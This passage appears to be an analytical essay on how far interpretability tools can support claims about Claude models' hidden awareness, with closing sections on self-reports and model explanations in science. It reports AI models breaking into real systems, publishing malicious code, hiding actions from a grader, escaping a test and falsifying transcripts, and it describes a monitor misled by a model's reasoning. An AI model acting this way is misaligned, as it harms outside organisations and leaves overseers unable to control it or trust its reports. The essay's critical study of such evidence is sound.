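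Because the researchers changed the activations rather than only reading them, the result is evidence about causes. But any large enough change can disturb a model, and that alone might produce some bad behaviour. The natural null model is a set of random directions of the same size, subtracted in the same way. The chosen direction might also represent something broader than test recognition, such as general caution. The 8 per cent is the rate of misbehaviour under one intervention, not the method's error rate or a forecast of how the model will behave in real use. Developers can act on weaker evidence than a court would require, so the result still gives them good reason to distrust a score of zero.

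*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the natural language autoencoder (NLA), an activation verbaliser that Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. One copy of the model turns an activation into a paragraph of English, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that paragraph. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original but doesn't directly reward the paragraph for being true, so a paragraph could in principle help the second copy rebuild the activation while misleading a human reader.

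In one test, the model could have blackmailed someone. In some runs it declined and wrote nothing about being tested, but the NLA's paragraph included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Anthropic interprets this as awareness that the model did not put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies by using other interpretability techniques and varying the prompts. They also report that AI auditors with NLAs outperformed baselines at investigating a model with planted misalignment.

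These checks make the finding more credible, but they don't measure the method's false positive rate. The blackmail scenario was contrived, and the NLA might have inferred this from the text encoded in the activations even if the tested model had not. To measure the rate, Anthropic would need conversations that look just as contrived but are known not to have made the model suspicious, and nobody has an independent way to label those.

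The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview used evidence from inside the model to support a more serious claim. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic's tools detected features related to concealment and strategic manipulation while the model was taking forbidden actions. In one training episode, the model apparently worked out how to hide its actions from the program grading it, without writing this down. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model.

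Anthropic studied such behaviour with sparse autoencoders, verbalisers and "emotion vectors", directions in the activations named after emotions. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out that the system card does not report results from its two main toolkits together for the episodes that matter most for alignment. The published results therefore fit two hypotheses, that the vectors track something that works like an emotion and influences the model's conduct, or that they track only the kind of situation the model is in. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this underspecification, and applying both toolkits to the same episodes would be one way to reduce it.

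In the summary of the later system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic goes further and writes that its interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". An active feature can show that information about a broken rule is present. Calling this awareness requires evidence that the model uses the information the way a person who knows an act is wrong would use it.

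### An investigation of real break-ins

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public repository for Python programs, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model kept writing that the internet was simulated. Asking whether it was mistaken or suspected that the internet was real is much like asking what someone knew in a lawsuit.

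For the assessment Anthropic published in September, investigators examined Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model that had broken into another company's system. They looked for doubt and rationalisation that the models had not expressed in writing, using NLAs and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

| What the tools looked for | How often they found it | Comparison reported |
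|---|---|---|
| Words such as "perhaps", where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated | 11.6% of word positions | 8.2% in a matched control |
| A "this is real" signal, where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None |
| Rationalisation in Mythos 5's answers to later questions | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None |
| Rationalisation in the research model's answers | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | No reliable signal in answers where it chose to stop |

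The finding looks modest compared with the control in the first row. If 8.2 per cent is the background rate, about seven in ten of the positions with a hedging signal would have had one anyway. Anthropic gives no confidence interval, and positions in a single transcript are not independent.

The comparison in the last row may be weaker than it looks because the comparison group may have been small. On one question, the research model gave 225 answers saying it would not proceed against a real target, but it then continued with its task in 210 of them, leaving 15. If the comparison group had consisted of only those 15 answers, there would have been about a 48 per cent chance of finding no signals even with a true rate of 10 in 210. Anthropic does not give the size of the group, which may have included answers to other questions.

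A useful null model for the second row would repeat the exercise in an actual simulation, where the model would be correct to write that its surroundings were simulated. If the NLA still gave a "this is real" signal for about 19 per cent of such actions, the original 44 would not be evidence of hidden doubt. Anthropic suggests an innocent explanation for the third row. The model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, so an NLA paragraph about "building a justification for continuing" may only describe that text.

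The conclusion depends more on behavioural evidence. Investigators showed other copies of Mythos 5 the result of each of its actions, without the surrounding transcript. The copies classified 79 per cent of the results as signs of a real system, whereas the original run had clearly done so for about 1 per cent. These figures are not quite comparable, because the copies had to answer the question and the original run did not, leaving it unaddressed 27 per cent of the time. But this difference does not explain why the original run attributed 72 per cent of the results to a simulation.

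The investigators also edited the transcript at a point just before the model committed to publishing the package, then reran the model from there. When they added stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent. It still pursued targets outside the exercise in roughly 45 per cent of runs, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route to publish the package. These experiments changed the text that the model read, not the activations that the NLA had interpreted, so they do not test the NLA's findings directly.

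Anthropic accurately describes its evidence from the model's internals as "weakly suggestive" and inconclusive on its own. The assessment gives no error rate for either tool. The company agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and published the Mythos 5 transcript. Outsiders can use the transcript to recheck the behavioural findings, but they need the model's weights to repeat the findings about its internals.

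A second investigation concerned an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The company's interpretability team lists this October assessment and the September one among the investigations it has invested in. In the institute's own inquiry, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and questioned the model. They found that it often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This confirms the behaviour from outside Anthropic, but it does not confirm any reading of the activations.

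*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better because of better training or because of greater awareness of being tested. Subtracting a test-awareness direction, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, could help decide between these explanations if subtracting random directions did not have the same effect.

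### What the laboratories say about their own tools

Anthropic warns that NLAs can confabulate and that the template lens gives only single-word scores. It treats agreement between the two as meaningful evidence that a concept was present, but both tools read the same activations, and Anthropic does not measure how often they are wrong together. Its investigators trust the model's written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Experience helps investigators notice oddities, but PCAST rejected it as a substitute for measured accuracy in forensic science.

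The tools also change quickly. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes a new version of the Jacobian lens, another Anthropic tool for reading concepts from a model's middle layers. The original averaged measurements from many positions in a text, and some were noisy enough to corrupt the result. The new version discards most of the noisy measurements and filters out spurious words. An investigator who used the old version would be wise to rerun the analysis.

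In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work, towards research that can help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes the written record less useful. Less written reasoning increases the need for internal evidence but doesn't make that evidence more accurate. It may even make the evidence harder to verify, because investigators often check internal findings against what the model wrote.

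A year earlier, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind had made a similar change, giving up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of methods whose progress they could measure on practical problems. They wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as long tasks in complex environments. The break-ins were tasks of this kind, with runs lasting 10 to 34 hours.

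Nanda also distinguishes positive from negative findings. In a remark that Henry (2026) quotes in *Whatever the Odds*, Nanda is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". The reason is that the false negative rate is unknown. A positive finding demonstrates misalignment only if investigators confirm it, since auditors have raised alarms about ordinary models with nothing planted in them. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the confirmation came from an intervention that changed behaviour, and a feature labelled "concealment" needs comparable confirmation before it can demonstrate misalignment.

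### The model's own account of its conduct

In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. This first account of the break-ins relied on what the models had written, and in September the company acknowledged that this was too little evidence for such a firm conclusion about the models' beliefs.

One of Anthropic's AI monitors made much the same mistake when the company later ran it on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the situation as having no real stakes. It flagged about 50 per cent when the reasoning was removed.

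*Who Put the I in AI* (Šekrst, 2026) asks when a model's statement about itself is admissible as evidence for what it says, in the philosophical sense of "admissible" rather than that of Rule 702. The paper requires that the word "I" refer to the system producing the statement and that the statement depend on the state it reports. A person's remark about the weather is evidence because the weather is one of the reasons for making it. If a model's remark about itself depends only on its training text, the remark is evidence about that text rather than the model's state.

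Šekrst tested language models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. One model, asked 25 times whether it was conscious, denied it 23 times. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious 19 times. Asked to write a diary as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts. The usual wording of the denials can be traced to the example conversations used in later training. The phrase "as an AI language model" appeared well over 2,000 times per billion tokens in those conversations, but no more than 0.28 times per billion in the text collections used for the first stage of training. The denials are therefore no better than the claims as evidence of whether a model is conscious.

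To test whether a model's reports depend on the states they describe, a researcher has to change the state and see whether the report changes accordingly. Reading more of the model's output cannot settle this. Even an intervention can change something other than the intended state, as Šekrst shows with an earlier experiment that added a "consciousness" direction to a model's activations. The experimenters had built the direction from the difference between answers that affirmed consciousness and answers that denied it. Adding it made the model affirm consciousness more often, which shows that the report depends on whatever produces such reports, but not that it depends on consciousness.

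The figures come from small models answering questions about inner experience, so they do not apply to Mythos 5, but the two conditions do. Reports about conduct are also easier to test than reports about experience. If the bank's model cites missed payments as the reason for refusing an applicant, an expert can delete the missed payments and check whether both the decision and the stated reason change. Nobody knows how to run the equivalent test on a model's denials of consciousness, because it would require switching consciousness off.

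In such tests, Mythos 5's statements about whether the target was real responded to evidence, as the edited transcripts show, but its actions mostly did not. Its answers also depended on who it expected to read them. When investigators described a question as a private note that no operator would read, the share of answers in which it admitted possible harm rose from 13 to 27 per cent.

A model's admission of bias should be treated as carefully as a denial. Anthropic gave the transcripts to newer models as though they were the models' own and asked about the reasoning in them. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 admitted bias almost every time, although neither had taken the actions. They may have assessed the text well, but they could not have been recalling their own reasoning. When the original model admits bias, it too may only be judging the transcript.

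Investigators sometimes have only transcripts to work from. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved. The agents had researched ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated had been falsified in places. A record of the model's internal states might have been harder for the agents to falsify, but the investigators' report does not mention one.

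### From a model's explanation to a fact about the world

Scientists who learn from a model need to make two inferences. They first infer from an explanation how the model works, for example that the network predicts antibiotic activity because of a particular part of a molecule. They then infer from the model that this part of the molecule really helps to kill bacteria.

In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured the antibiotic activity of 39,312 compounds and their toxicity to human cells, trained networks on the results and used the networks to score about 12 million other compounds. For promising compounds, they searched for a "rationale", a part of the molecule that was enough by itself for the network to predict high activity. Rationales shared by several compounds suggested new structural classes of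 antibiotic.

Wong and colleagues ran an independent experiment, testing 283 compounds in the laboratory. They found that the compounds active against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* were concentrated in the classes identified from the rationales. One class worked against MRSA, a strain that resists common antibiotics, and reduced the number of bacteria in infected mice.

The mouse results are strong evidence about the compounds but weaker evidence that the explanation was faithful. If the network's predictions are good, some of its highest-scoring compounds will kill bacteria even if the rationales are arbitrary. The network might also have relied on a different part of the molecule that usually occurs alongside the rationale. The concentration of active compounds in the suggested classes is some evidence for the rationales, because it shows that they pointed towards something useful.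 Chemists can test a rationale more directly by making nearly identical molecules that differ only in that part, then measuring both the network's prediction and the effect on bacteria. A change in the prediction supports the inference that the network relied on that part, and a change in the effect on bacteria supports the inference that the part contributes to killing them.

The second inference can fail even when the first is sound. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used X-rays from hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia, about 34 per cent in one and 1 per cent in another. A network could tell almost perfectly which system an X-ray came from. Heat maps for that network highlighted the corners of the images, including a metal token that technicians place beside the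 patient. A network trained to detect pneumonia on the combined X-rays could therefore score well partly by recognising the hospital.

An explanation that named the token as a reason for such a network's prediction could be entirely faithful, even though the token has nothing to do with the lungs. The researchers' pneumonia network did worse on X-rays from a third hospital system, where the link between hospital and disease no longer helped. A biomarker suggested by a model likewise needs to be tested on patients from places that did not supply the training data, preferably with a measurement that does not involve the model.
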